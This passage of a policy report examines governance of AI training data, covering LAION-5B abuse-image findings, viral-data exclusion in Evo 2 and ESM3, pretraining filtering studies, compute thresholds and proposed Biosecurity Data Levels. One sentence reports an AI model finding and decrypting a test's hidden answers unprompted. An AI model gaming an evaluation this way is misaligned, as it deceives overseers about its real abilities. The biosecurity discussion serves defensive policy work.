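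"Ensure" is too strong, because section 111 permits testing without requiring it. An amendment to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* from Baroness Kidron and other members of the House of Lords would have required providers of online services, including large language models, to assess the risk that people would use their services to create abuse images. Providers regulated by the Online Safety Act would have had to report any risk to Ofcom, the communications regulator, within two working days and agree on steps to reduce it. Section 72 as enacted contains no such duty, so a careless developer can avoid learning about a problem by not applying to test for it.

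### Abuse images in a training dataset

The section 111 defence is about testing tools, and it's unclear how far it would help a developer who wanted to search a training dataset for illegal images. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, published in December 2023 by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, showed the need for such searches. It examined LAION-5B, a dataset of about 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. The German non-profit LAION released the dataset in 2022, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

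Thiel could not lawfully browse the pictures, so he started with entries that LAION's own software had marked as probably explicit and used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. He also searched for entries similar to the matches, and sent suspected material to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can verify it.

He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. The real number was probably higher, because many links no longer worked and fingerprints only detect images that somebody has already catalogued. Even so, the suspected entries made up only about one in 1.8 million, so a random check of a million entries would most likely have found none. A developer therefore needs specialised tools and outside help to find such material.

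LAION took LAION-5B and an older dataset offline when the findings came out. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries. LAION had removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and Stanford, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. It compared fingerprints of the links and images, so its staff never had to view the material.

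The clean-up took about eight months and couldn't undo the earlier training. Runway, one of the companies behind Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed that model from Hugging Face around the same time, but people had already downloaded copies.

It's also unclear how much the illegal images contributed to what the models could do. Thiel thought they probably had some influence, but pointed out that a model can combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sex. Removing every illegal image from a dataset may therefore not stop a model from producing new ones, though it is still worth doing because each image is a record of a crime against a child. Developers would do more to prevent new images by giving up either pornography or ordinary pictures of children as training data.

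### What each approach needs

The FDA asks for evidence about design when a company enters the market, while the UK offence prohibits making the tool at all. In the terms used for the other laws, they compare as follows:

| | FDA review | UK offence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Selling a medical device | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying the tool |
| Reach | Design, data collection, training, release and later retraining | Training, internal use and release |
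| Power | To see, set conditions and refuse release | To prosecute |
| What lawmakers had to define narrowly | The device's intended use | The purpose of the tool |

The FDA's approach works because the X-ray reader does one task and radiologists can mostly agree on the right answer. The company can therefore write requirements, choose representative data and set a pass mark, and the FDA can check all three. The approach also works because the company wants to sell the device. A hospital that builds a similar tool for its own patients generally doesn't go through this review.

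A general-purpose chatbot might be asked to comment on an X-ray or write a wedding speech, so there is no agreed list of patients, or even of tasks, that its training data should represent. A change plan would be even harder to write, because the developer hopes that the next round of training will improve thousands of abilities at once and can't list them all in advance with a test for each. The FDA decides whether software is a medical device largely by the use its seller intends, so a company can often stay outside the rules by not marketing its chatbot for diagnosis.

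The UK offence applies only to tools made for creating abuse images. Hardly anyone outside law enforcement and safety testing has a good reason to own one, so Parliament could ban possession without weighing harms against benefits. In its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the government promises that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The purpose requirement makes that plausible, because an ordinary image generator may be able to produce the same pictures, but its developer didn't make it for that. A ban on every tool capable of producing them would probably have covered most image generators.

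The government has to deal with general-purpose tools in other ways. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reports that the Act also requires AI chatbots such as Grok to protect users from illegal content. This rule covers what a model produces in use and leaves the developer to decide what to change earlier in development.

Biological models are harder to oversee than medical devices or image generators. A ban on models that design viral proteins would also restrict vaccine research, and nobody can safely check a dangerous design the way a radiologist checks an X-ray. Developers can still leave material out of the training data, and some have left out virus genomes. That may hinder vaccine researchers, whereas removing known abuse images takes nothing from lawful users.

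## How developers chose the training data of Evo 2 and ESM3

Evo 2 and ESM3 are probably the best-known biological models whose developers left data on viruses out of the training data. No law required this. Careful developers may take such precautions voluntarily, but most developers of biological models do much less.

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, developed Evo 2 with partners including the chipmaker Nvidia. The model learns by predicting the next letter of a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. It can then estimate how likely a sequence is to occur in nature. A mutation that makes a sequence much less likely is often harmful, so these estimates can help researchers interpret a patient's genes. Brixi and colleagues built a classifier on top of Evo 2 for mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. The classifier scored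 0.95 out of 1 on the scale used earlier for the X-ray models. Evo 2 can also write new DNA, including sequences as long as the genome of a very small bacterium.

The company EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 on the amino acid sequences, three-dimensional shapes and functions of proteins. The model learned to fill in hidden parts of this data, so a researcher can specify part of a shape or a function and the model proposes a protein to match. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2025) describes three sizes of the model, with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. EvolutionaryScale published the weights of a small version and announced access to some of its models through an API (*ESM3*).

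### What they left out, and who decided

The Evo 2 team assembled about 8.8 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, archaea (another group of single-celled organisms), eukaryotes (which include animals, plants and fungi) and bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). It left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, including viruses of humans, livestock and crops.

The developers made this decision themselves, as they had for the previous model, Evo 1. After Evo 1 came out, Doni Bloomfield and other biosecurity experts argued in *Science* in 2024 that governments should evaluate advanced biological models and impose safety measures where necessary. The Evo 2 developers, Brixi and colleagues, then worked with these experts on data exclusion and safety tests. At least three of the experts, including Jaspreet Pannu of Stanford, co-authored the Evo 2 paper. The collaboration gave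 the experts influence while the developers could still change the model, but it also means that the experts weren't independent reviewers.

Arc released Evo 2's weights in February 2025, well before peer review, and *Nature* published *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* in March 2026. The journal's referees could therefore criticise the exclusion but couldn't stop the release.

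EvolutionaryScale removed data related to viruses from the training set of the open version of ESM3, along with some proteins from organisms on the US government's list of dangerous agents and toxins, according to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. It also filtered the keywords that the model uses to describe what a protein does. The ESM3 paper reports that the data filter removed 10.6 million sequences. The open model's training data included 2.78 billion natural proteins, so the company removed less than half a percent of its data.

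### How the exclusion affected Evo 2

Brixi and colleagues tested Evo 2 on viruses in three ways. They first measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of options a model is choosing between at each step. DNA has four letters, so random guessing gives a perplexity of 4, and predicting every letter correctly with complete certainty gives a perplexity of 1. Evo 2's perplexity was consistently higher on dangerous viruses from the government list than on bacteriophages.

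The second test used 18 sets of laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins from viruses that infect humans. The team found no correlation between Evo 2's estimates and the measurements, although Evo 2 was competitive with the best comparable models on bacterial and human proteins. In the third test, the team gave the model part of a viral protein and measured how much of the rest it could reproduce. The model did about as well as random guessing.

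These results suggest that the exclusion worked, but they don't show exactly how much of Evo 2's weakness on viruses it caused, because the team didn't train a second version with the viral genomes included and some viruses may be hard to predict anyway. Brixi and colleagues caution that later training on the missing data can restore some of the capability.

Excluding the viral genomes from Evo 2's training data hinders legitimate research as well as harmful uses. For example, the model does not help a laboratory that wants to know which mutations a flu virus could tolerate, perhaps to design a longer-lasting vaccine.

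### Filtering the data of language models

Researchers have trained otherwise similar language models with and without hazardous material in their training data, which provides the missing comparison. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They used a classifier to score documents for dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed those that scored above a cut-off, and trained a model from scratch on the rest.

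On a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

The researchers found no significant loss in ordinary abilities such as coding and general knowledge. However, the unfiltered model was only about nine points better than guessing, so the experiment doesn't reveal much about a model with expert knowledge of the subject.

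Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues got a stronger result in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered text on biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, and the filtering added less than 1% to the compute. The filtered models scored little better than chance on questions about such threats, but about as well as unfiltered models on general tests. Malicious retraining was also much less effective on them than on models whose developers had added safeguards after training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so filtering protects less when a model can search the web.

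Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering out individual words and word fragments removed as much medical knowledge as filtering out whole documents, with less damage to other abilities. Filtering also had a greater effect on larger models. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with 7,000 times less compute. This is encouraging for developers of large models, although the largest model tested had under 2 billion parameters.

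Some companies already filter their data this way. In 2025, OpenAI filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the pretraining data for its open-weight gpt-oss models. The evidence from language models is better controlled than that from Evo 2, but it may not fully apply to DNA. Dangerous knowledge in text is spread across textbooks, papers and forum posts, and a classifier has to recognise it in each. Genome databases usually record which organism a virus infects, so developers can find the relevant entries more easily. With DNA, deciding which viruses to leave out is harder than finding them.

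### Which thresholds Evo 2 meets

Training Evo 2 took about 2.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Setting aside when each rule was in force, the thresholds described earlier would treat it as follows:

| Rule | Threshold | Evo 2's compute relative to it | Would the rule cover Evo 2? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 executive order, biological models | 10<sup>23</sup> | 22.5 times | Probably |
| 2023 executive order, other models | 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.25% | No |
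| 2024 proposed reporting rule | 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.25% | No |
| EU rule of thumb for general-purpose models | 10<sup>23</sup>, and generates language, images or video | 22.5 times | Probably not, because it generates DNA |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10<sup>25</sup>, general-purpose models only | 22.5% | No |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10<sup>26</sup> and a cost of over $100 million | 2.25% | No |
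| California, New York and Illinois laws | 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.25% | No |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.25% | No |

The 2026 federal testing framework, which has no compute threshold, wouldn't cover Evo 2 either.

Only the biological threshold in the 2023 order clearly fits Evo 2. The team downloaded its eukaryotic genomes on 31 May 2024 and released the model the following February, so much of the training probably took place while the order was in force. But Trump revoked the order about a month before the release. The order also applied to "companies", and it isn't obvious that Arc, a non-profit institute, was one. If it was, Arc would have had to report its training and hand over its safety tests, but the government couldn't have told it to exclude any viruses from the training data.

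The smaller versions show how arbitrary the threshold can be. Arc describes one version of Evo 2 as having 7 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 2.4 trillion letters of data takes 1.01 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, just above the threshold. The paper gives a more precise count of 6.5 billion parameters, which lowers the total to 9.4 × 10<sup>22</sup>, just below it. For the open version of ESM3, one pass over its 771 billion training tokens would take about 6.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, a fifteenth of the threshold. The order would have covered the 98-billion-parameter version of ESM3, which its developer can withdraw, but probably not the open version, which anyone can download.

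A more basic problem is that a regulator looking only at compute couldn't detect the most important decision here, which was to exclude viral genomes from Evo 2's training data. These genomes are short, so training Evo 2 with them would have taken almost the same amount of compute.

### Why rules for large companies fit badly

Lowering the thresholds would bring in more biological models, but not necessarily the most dangerous ones. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, covers models whose reported training compute ranges from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Epoch AI thinks that progress in biology depends more on the quality and availability of data than on compute, and that this may be especially true of capabilities that people could misuse.

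*ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests for models of viral DNA and RNA, includes a task of predicting which kind of host a virus infects. In one version of this test, BLAST, a search program from 1990 that involves no AI training, scored 91.9. A simple neural network scored 85.3, and DNABERT-S, a DNA model pretrained on a diverse range of genomes including viruses, scored 80.6. DNABERT-S did better than both at sorting viruses into their taxonomic groups. These results show that more pretraining doesn't guarantee better performance on viruses. They don't show that small models are good at design, because neither task involves designing anything.

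Many developers also start from someone else's model. In Epoch AI's database, 253 of the 1,196 models are adaptations of an existing one, and 58 of those build on ESM-2, a predecessor of ESM3. Adapting a model usually takes far less compute than training one from scratch, so a rule based on compute will miss most of these adaptations unless it also counts the compute used to train the original model.

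Universities build most of the biological models that Epoch AI could trace, although companies are more prominent among the best-known ones. The American state laws reserve their most demanding duties for developers with large revenues, but a university group may have a few researchers, a grant that ends next year and no product. Such a group could fill in a form about its training data, but it would struggle to pay for an annual audit or staff a round-the-clock incident office.

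Duties that apply after release are less effective when a model's weights are open, because a university group can't monitor or withdraw the copies people have downloaded. The group's most important safety decisions therefore come before publication, and the company rules mostly don't cover them.

Rules for large companies could still help indirectly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that general-purpose agents can help people choose and operate specialised biological tools, which reduces the expertise they need. A company that controls such an agent can make it refuse dangerous work with a small tool that no threshold covers. This doesn't stop experts who can use the tool unaided, or people with an open-weight agent.

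### How common safeguards are

Safeguards like those in Evo 2 are rare. Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* describes Epoch AI's 2025 survey of more than 360 biological models. Fewer than 3% had any safeguards, such as data filtering, risk evaluations, refusals or limits on access. The most capable models tended to have more safeguards.

The later survey of 1,196 models found documented safeguards in 3.2%. This is slightly higher than the earlier figure, but it includes general-purpose language models such as GPT and Claude, 95% of which have safeguards. Among the other models, 1.4%, or about 17, have documented safeguards. Developers filtered the training data for roughly 35% of those 17, or about six models, including Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3.

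Language models extracted most of this information from papers. Epoch AI's staff checked every safeguard the language models reported, but the search may have missed some, and the staff had little insight into models that drug companies keep private. The low figure doesn't mean that 98.6% of developers were careless, because some models, such as one that predicts whether a pill will dissolve in the stomach, don't need a biosecurity safeguard.

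For their Global Risk Index, the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, identified 1,131 biological tools from 76 countries and chose 57 leading ones for closer study. They assessed what each tool could contribute to misuse, how mature it was, and how easily people could get it. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 of the 57 "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 "Amber", meaning someone should follow up case by case.

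*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the 13 tools in its highest category are open source. The 57 tools it rated came from 24 countries, so no single government could oversee them all. The researchers picked these 57 for being advanced, so the ratings don't apply to the other thousand or so tools. Even so, a regulator could examine 13 tools closely. The index identified them by what they can do instead of how much compute they used, but experts have to keep repeating the assessment. RAND is building a continuously updated version, partly because the original is a snapshot.

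### Whether to leave the choice to developers

Developers know their data and can act before a legislature has agreed on a definition. Evo 2's developers excluded eukaryotic viruses without waiting for a rule, and consulted people who had publicly criticised their earlier model. A government that had tried to legislate the exclusion in 2023 might have chosen the wrong viruses, or banned viral data altogether. In Epoch AI's database, 38 models used GISAID, a collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences, mostly for work on pathogens. Some of that work probably helps health agencies track outbreaks, and a broad ban on viral data would stop it.

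When excluding data would make a model useless, developers can choose a different safeguard. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, proposes "managed access", in which developers check who a user is and give fuller access to people with a legitimate need. A vaccine laboratory could then use a model trained on viruses without the developer publishing the weights. Managed access gives up some of the benefits of openness. In Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains*, Anthony Costa of Nvidia, an Arc partner, praises the broad release of Evo 2 for helping scientists around the world in their work on health and disease. Openness also lets outsiders inspect the training data and confirm what the developers left out.

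The main weakness of leaving the choice to developers is that one developer's restraint doesn't bind the others. If a second group trains a similar model on human viruses and publishes the weights, the capability becomes available even though Evo 2's developers excluded such data. Few groups can train a model as large as Evo 2 yet, because it costs millions of dollars, but the smaller tools in the Global Risk Index suggest that cost won't prevent some dangerous tasks. The incentives are also uneven, because a research group gains publications and users from a more capable model, while the public bears most of the harm if someone misuses it.

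Harvard's Belfer Center argues that governance of the most advanced AI depends too much on voluntary restraint, because companies' safety frameworks and tests don't follow a common standard. In biology, most developers have no framework. Outsiders also can't easily check closed models. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a 2026 commentary, points out that a model's abilities depend on its data, so if the data are private or under state control, outsiders may not know what the model can do.

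The evidence so far favours some outside requirement, though probably a narrow one. Responsible developers can make sensible decisions without a regulator, as Evo 2's did, but only about six of more than a thousand models have filtered data, which is weak evidence that others will follow. A duty to assess the risk and record the decision would put little burden on a small laboratory, and could be limited to models that handle pathogen data or design biological sequences. It wouldn't stop a determined developer from using dangerous data. Governments could do more to prevent this by controlling access to the data, as the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels would.

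## A proposal to restrict pathogen data before training

In February 2026, Doni Bloomfield, Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues proposed controls of this kind in a *Science* article, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*. Their proposal would sort new data about viruses into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) and restrict access to the riskier data, so that fewer people could train a dangerous model. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), gives more detail.

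The idea came out of a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists discussed the safety of genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers at the anniversary meeting endorsed controls on data in principle. The five tiers are one group's attempt to design those controls.

### What each tier covers

A dataset's tier depends on what an AI model could learn from it, so data about the same virus can fall into several tiers. The virus's genome alone would usually be at BDL-1, while measurements of how its mutations affect its spread between people would be at BDL-3 or BDL-4. Biologists call measurements that link a virus's genes to its behaviour "functional data".

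The access rules in this table combine the companion paper with a summary of the *Science* article by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center:

| Tier | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Registered users, whose activity the database monitors |
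| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals jump between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Users who have proved their identity and institution |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Users with approval for a particular project, inside a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | What would make a potential pandemic virus worse than its known natural forms | Users who pass screening first, inside a secure environment where the government reviews what leaves |

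The names are modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are otherwise unrelated, so data at BDL-3 needn't come from a biosafety level 3 laboratory.

Most biological data would stay open. In *Bioinfohazards*, The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with Pannu, host Nathan Labenz gives an estimate that the extra restrictions would affect about 1% of biological data. The four restricted tiers cover only viruses, so data about the bacterium that causes anthrax would be at BDL-0. Pannu explains in the interview that anthrax doesn't spread between people and that antibiotics work against it, whereas a new pandemic virus could do far more damage.

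The controls at the lower tiers are mostly ordinary computer security. A database would log each download, limit how much one person can take, and flag unusual behaviour, such as a researcher copying thousands of files the week before leaving a job. Higher tiers add physical security keys, decoy records that raise an alarm when opened, and watermarks, which could help officials trace a leak. To watermark a sequence, the database's operators can hide an identifier in it by choosing among three-letter DNA codes for the same protein building block.

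Some of these tools aren't ready. Watermarks don't reliably survive editing, and anomaly detection produces false alarms if nobody knows what normal use looks like. The plan for BDL-3 includes confidential computing, which hides data even from the people who run the computers, but Bloomfield and colleagues concede that keeping data hidden throughout a research project "may be very difficult or impossible".

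### Computing on data that researchers cannot take away

The most important control at the top two tiers is the trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data permanently. Researchers send their code to the system, and only checked results leave it. Health researchers already work this way on England's OpenSAFELY platform, set up in 2020, which lets them analyse patient records without seeing them. Pannu says the records cover 95% of the UK population.

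For virus data, the process would go roughly as follows. A researcher signs an agreement about the purpose of the work and submits a program, which runs on an isolated machine that accepts no incoming internet connections and runs only approved software. A reviewer checks the results and blocks any that contain a dangerous sequence or instructions for making one. For example, the reviewer could release a table of averages but would block a list of the most harmful mutations.

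A model keeps much of what its training data taught it and can sometimes reproduce parts of the data exactly. Someone who took a copy of the trained model would therefore have most of what the data restriction was meant to protect. For this reason, Bloomfield and colleagues would prohibit the export of weights for models trained on the most hazardous data, which would extend the data rule to training and release.

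Nobody has yet shown that this works at scale for AI. Existing environments are mostly used for statistical analyses, and a large training run needs far more computing power. The operators would have to build their own clusters or make a deal with a large cloud company. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform, with user fees covering some of the running costs. Without one, small laboratories would probably struggle to comply.

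### One dataset from plan to access

Suppose a vaccine company plans to measure how mutations in a flu virus affect its ability to evade immunity. Under the proposal:

1. **Classification.** Before collecting any data, the lead researcher classifies the project, ideally with a simple tool that asks about the family of virus, the traits under study and the amount of data. The researcher chooses BDL-3.
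2. **Review.** An institutional or regional committee checks the choice by a guaranteed deadline, which might be 30 days. It decides on BDL-4, because the project could reveal variants that are worse than natural ones. For some especially worrying types of experiment, a national board would do the review itself.
3. **Appeal.** The company thinks the committee has misread the rules and appeals to an independent body, which restores BDL-3.
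4. **Access.** The company collects the data and puts it in a trusted research environment. A university group that wants to train a model on it proves who its members are, gets approval for the project and submits its code.

The first step is hard because the researcher has to classify the data before knowing the results. If the company unexpectedly finds a variant that spreads far more easily, the data may belong at BDL-4, so the rules would need a way to move a dataset to a higher level later.

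The rule applies when someone plans to collect certain data. The authorities can see the plan and set conditions on who uses the results, but they don't decide whether the company may do the experiment. The rule governs data collection directly and training indirectly, when an AI developer asks for the data. Unlike a compute threshold, it would subject a two-person laboratory to the same checks as the largest company.

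### The Pathogen Data Board

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would turn the tiers into detailed rules and revise them regularly. They suggest four principles for the board, each a response to a problem with earlier American rules on research.

The first is that rules should be clear enough to apply without much judgement. Under existing policy on risky research, scientists judge whether someone could have "reasonably anticipated" that an experiment would make a pathogen more infectious, and Bloomfield and colleagues criticise this as vague. Their own draft tiers use the same phrase, for data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something. The board would have to replace the phrase with lists of virus families, data types and quantities, as they recognise, and writing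 those lists is probably most of the work.

The second principle is that a neutral body should enforce the rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has often written such rules and left universities to apply them. Bloomfield and colleagues think this gives too much power to people with an interest in the research going ahead. Their plan still lets an institution's own committee do the first review in many cases, so the board would need to check some of those decisions.

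Under the third principle, researchers get a decision by a firm deadline and have a right to appeal it. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and scientists have complained that some of their decisions seem arbitrary.

The fourth is that the rules should bind everyone, including privately funded scientists. Many American biosafety rules apply only to institutions that take government grants, so the vaccine company could ignore them if it took no grants. If Congress does nothing, Bloomfield and colleagues would accept NIH grant conditions as a stopgap.

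### Data that is already public

The proposal covers only data that researchers have not yet created. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe the main genetic sequence databases as mostly open and the main protein structure databases as fully open. Nobody can take back the copies that people have already downloaded.

In a 2025 working paper, James Black, Pannu and others took Evo 2, whose developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, and trained it further on existing sequences from those viruses. The model became better at predicting human viruses it hadn't seen, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a study of protein models by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that filtering training data this way is effective and selective, but doesn't necessarily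 survive later fine-tuning.

These findings are a good argument for restricting data, since excluding viruses from training achieves less if anyone can download the missing data and add it back. But they also suggest that BDL-1 would do little, because so many viral genomes are already public. The case is stronger for functional data, which takes money and laboratory skill to produce. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite experts who see the shortage of large, high-quality datasets as a major bottleneck for biological AI. A rule about new data could still come in time if much of the most dangerous data doesn't exist yet.

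Even imperfect restrictions can help. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, Pannu objects to posting such data where "no one can track who downloads it". She argues in the podcast that even minor barriers would help against lone actors and small groups. A registration form won't stop someone with a stolen university account, but it creates a record for investigators. Labenz adds that AI agents will soon find any useful data left on the open internet. He points to Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.6 found the encrypted answers to a test online and decrypted them without anyone suggesting it.

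### Whether capabilities follow the data

The tiers are based on the assumption that a model mainly learns abilities close to its training data. Bloomfield and colleagues put functional data near the top because they think the link between a virus's genome and its behaviour is too complicated for a model to learn from genomes alone.

Bloomfield and colleagues also give the main evidence against this. Several models already predict viral fitness (roughly, how well a virus reproduces and spreads) from sequences without any functional data. If large models can generalise this way, a developer could get a BDL-3 capability from BDL-1 data. The board might then have to move ordinary genomes to a higher tier, which would restrict the data that public health agencies most need to share. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would then have to revise the framework.

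The review article *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts think excluding pathogen data may not limit dangerous capabilities much, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. AISI found that filtering did weaken the protein models in the intended area, which is evidence against the strongest version of this view. But its results don't show which kinds of data belong in which tier. Bloomfield and colleagues call for experiments that include or exclude particular datasets to find out.

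Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also think that nobody fully understands which data creates which risk, but they see this as a reason to act early, because a government can't undo the release of a dataset. This argument seems right for the small amount of data that links mutations to human transmission. It is less convincing for viral genomes in general, because the benefits of openness are larger and most of the data is already public.

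### Outbreaks and the case for open data

The World Health Organization considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for preventing, detecting and responding to epidemics. Critics also worry that restrictions would slow science and weaken international collaboration. A laboratory that shares its data openly gets corrections and new ideas from people it doesn't know, and an approval process would probably exclude some of those people.

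Bloomfield and colleagues reply that the framework leaves nearly all data open, and that hurried rules written after a disaster would be worse. They also think the framework could help open-source AI, because developers have less reason to keep a model's weights private if malicious users can't get the data needed to fine-tune it for harm. Common labelling standards would also make the data more useful to researchers with access.

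The proposal would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, continuing outbreak. Stephen Turner, a biologist at the University of Virginia, tests this exception against the early history of COVID-19 in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Scientists shared the first genome on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus enters human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were designing vaccines. Turner thinks much of this functional data might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. The restrictions would have had to be lifted before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was, and perhaps before the panel responsible for lifting them had met.

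Turner supports the framework overall and wants the exception to work without long deliberation. One option is to suspend the restrictions automatically when a health agency reports a cluster of cases from a new virus, and let the panel reimpose them later if the alarm was false. But the panel couldn't take back anything released in the meantime, and an automatic exception would release data about the viruses most likely to cause a pandemic.

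The exception also wouldn't help with research done before an outbreak. Pannu points out that vaccine designers knew which protein to target in 2020 because of earlier work on the first SARS virus. Under the proposal, some such data would be in a trusted research environment when the next outbreak began. Scientists who already had approval could use it immediately, so approving many vaccine researchers in advance would make sense.

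### Agreement between countries

Data crosses borders easily, so a strict American rule would achieve little if laboratories elsewhere published the same measurements. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that the framework will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules. They expect governments to cooperate because no country benefits when dangerous capabilities spread, and they cite the Human Genome Project as a successful example of agreement on data.

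Pannu argues in the podcast that China has as much interest as the United States in keeping the data away from terrorists, because a pandemic virus is a poor weapon for a state. It can't be aimed, and it would infect the state's own people unless they had all been vaccinated, which other countries would probably notice. *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026) adds that American laboratories produce most of the data that would fall into the higher tiers. If so, the United States could address much of the problem alone at first.

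A shared interest doesn't guarantee an agreement, because the United States and China both increasingly treat biological data as a strategic asset. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the Commerce Department to consider export controls on some training data, and they describe China's national gene bank as the most advanced example of a state treating such data as security infrastructure. A data rule meant to keep China behind in biotechnology would make it harder to persuade China to adopt a similar rule to prevent terrorism.

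### Controls on finished tools

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's plan for managed access, published in January 2026, deals with a later stage. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, sort finished tools into four levels of risk. The checks on a user depend on the level, and on whether the user gets the whole model or only access through an API:

| Risk level and example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
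| --- | --- | --- |
| 1: predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: a general model of proteins or DNA that nobody has validated in experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3: designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that avoid existing immunity | The same, if they have a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4: trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new functional data | The same, if they have a specific project that needs it | The same, if they have a reason to use it |

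The rules for an API are looser because the developer can monitor how people use the tool and revoke their access. An API also helps scientists who lack the computers or expertise to run a model themselves. For level 2, a developer might check only that a user has an institutional email address. For level 4, it would also confirm the user's identity, look for publications or other links to the scientific community, and check the project with the institution.

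Such checks favour scientists at famous universities, and several experts told Carter and Butchello that the checks could exclude legitimate users in poorer countries. The data tiers would have the same problem. Turner writes in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that researchers advance their academic careers by releasing code and weights openly, and that promotion committees give little credit for releasing a model under managed access. Running a managed-access service for years also costs money.

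The two plans depend on each other. Carter and Butchello note that anyone with a model's code, its training data and enough computing power can build an equivalent model, so restricting a tool does less good when its data is public. Data tiers would stop people from doing this with new data. But a developer could register for BDL-1 data, lawfully train a model on it and publish the weights, and only a rule about tools would address that. NTI's plan is advice to developers, funders and hosting platforms, whereas Bloomfield and colleagues want legislation.

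### The RAND and Belfer recommendations

In August 2026 two larger reports recommended tiered access to data. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* describes a RAND report with nine measures to prevent a large biological attack, including limits on information and materials, detection of misuse, and better public health preparation to deter attackers. The RAND report's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that most of the dangerous thresholds in AI and biology "have not yet been crossed". She supports large new projects to produce biological data, but would reserve the datasets most open to misuse for legitimate scientists. She worries more about open data from universities than about data from drug companies, which already keep much of it secret for commercial reasons.

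The Belfer report has a more detailed plan for government. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend that:

- NIH extend the tiered system it uses for human genetic data to more of the datasets used in AI training
- Congress create a central office to set common standards, store biological data and manage access to it, including synthetic data that AI models generate
- developers of frontier models disclose which categories of biological data they trained on
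- the government give accredited researchers a faster route to restricted data
- developers of leading biological design tools assess the risk of misuse before they publish a model's weights

The disclosure rule would partly fill the biggest gap in the Biosecurity Data Levels, because it would apply to old data as well as new. A regulator could learn that a developer had trained on public viral genomes even though no tier restricted them. But as written, the rule covers only developers of frontier models, so it would miss most university groups.

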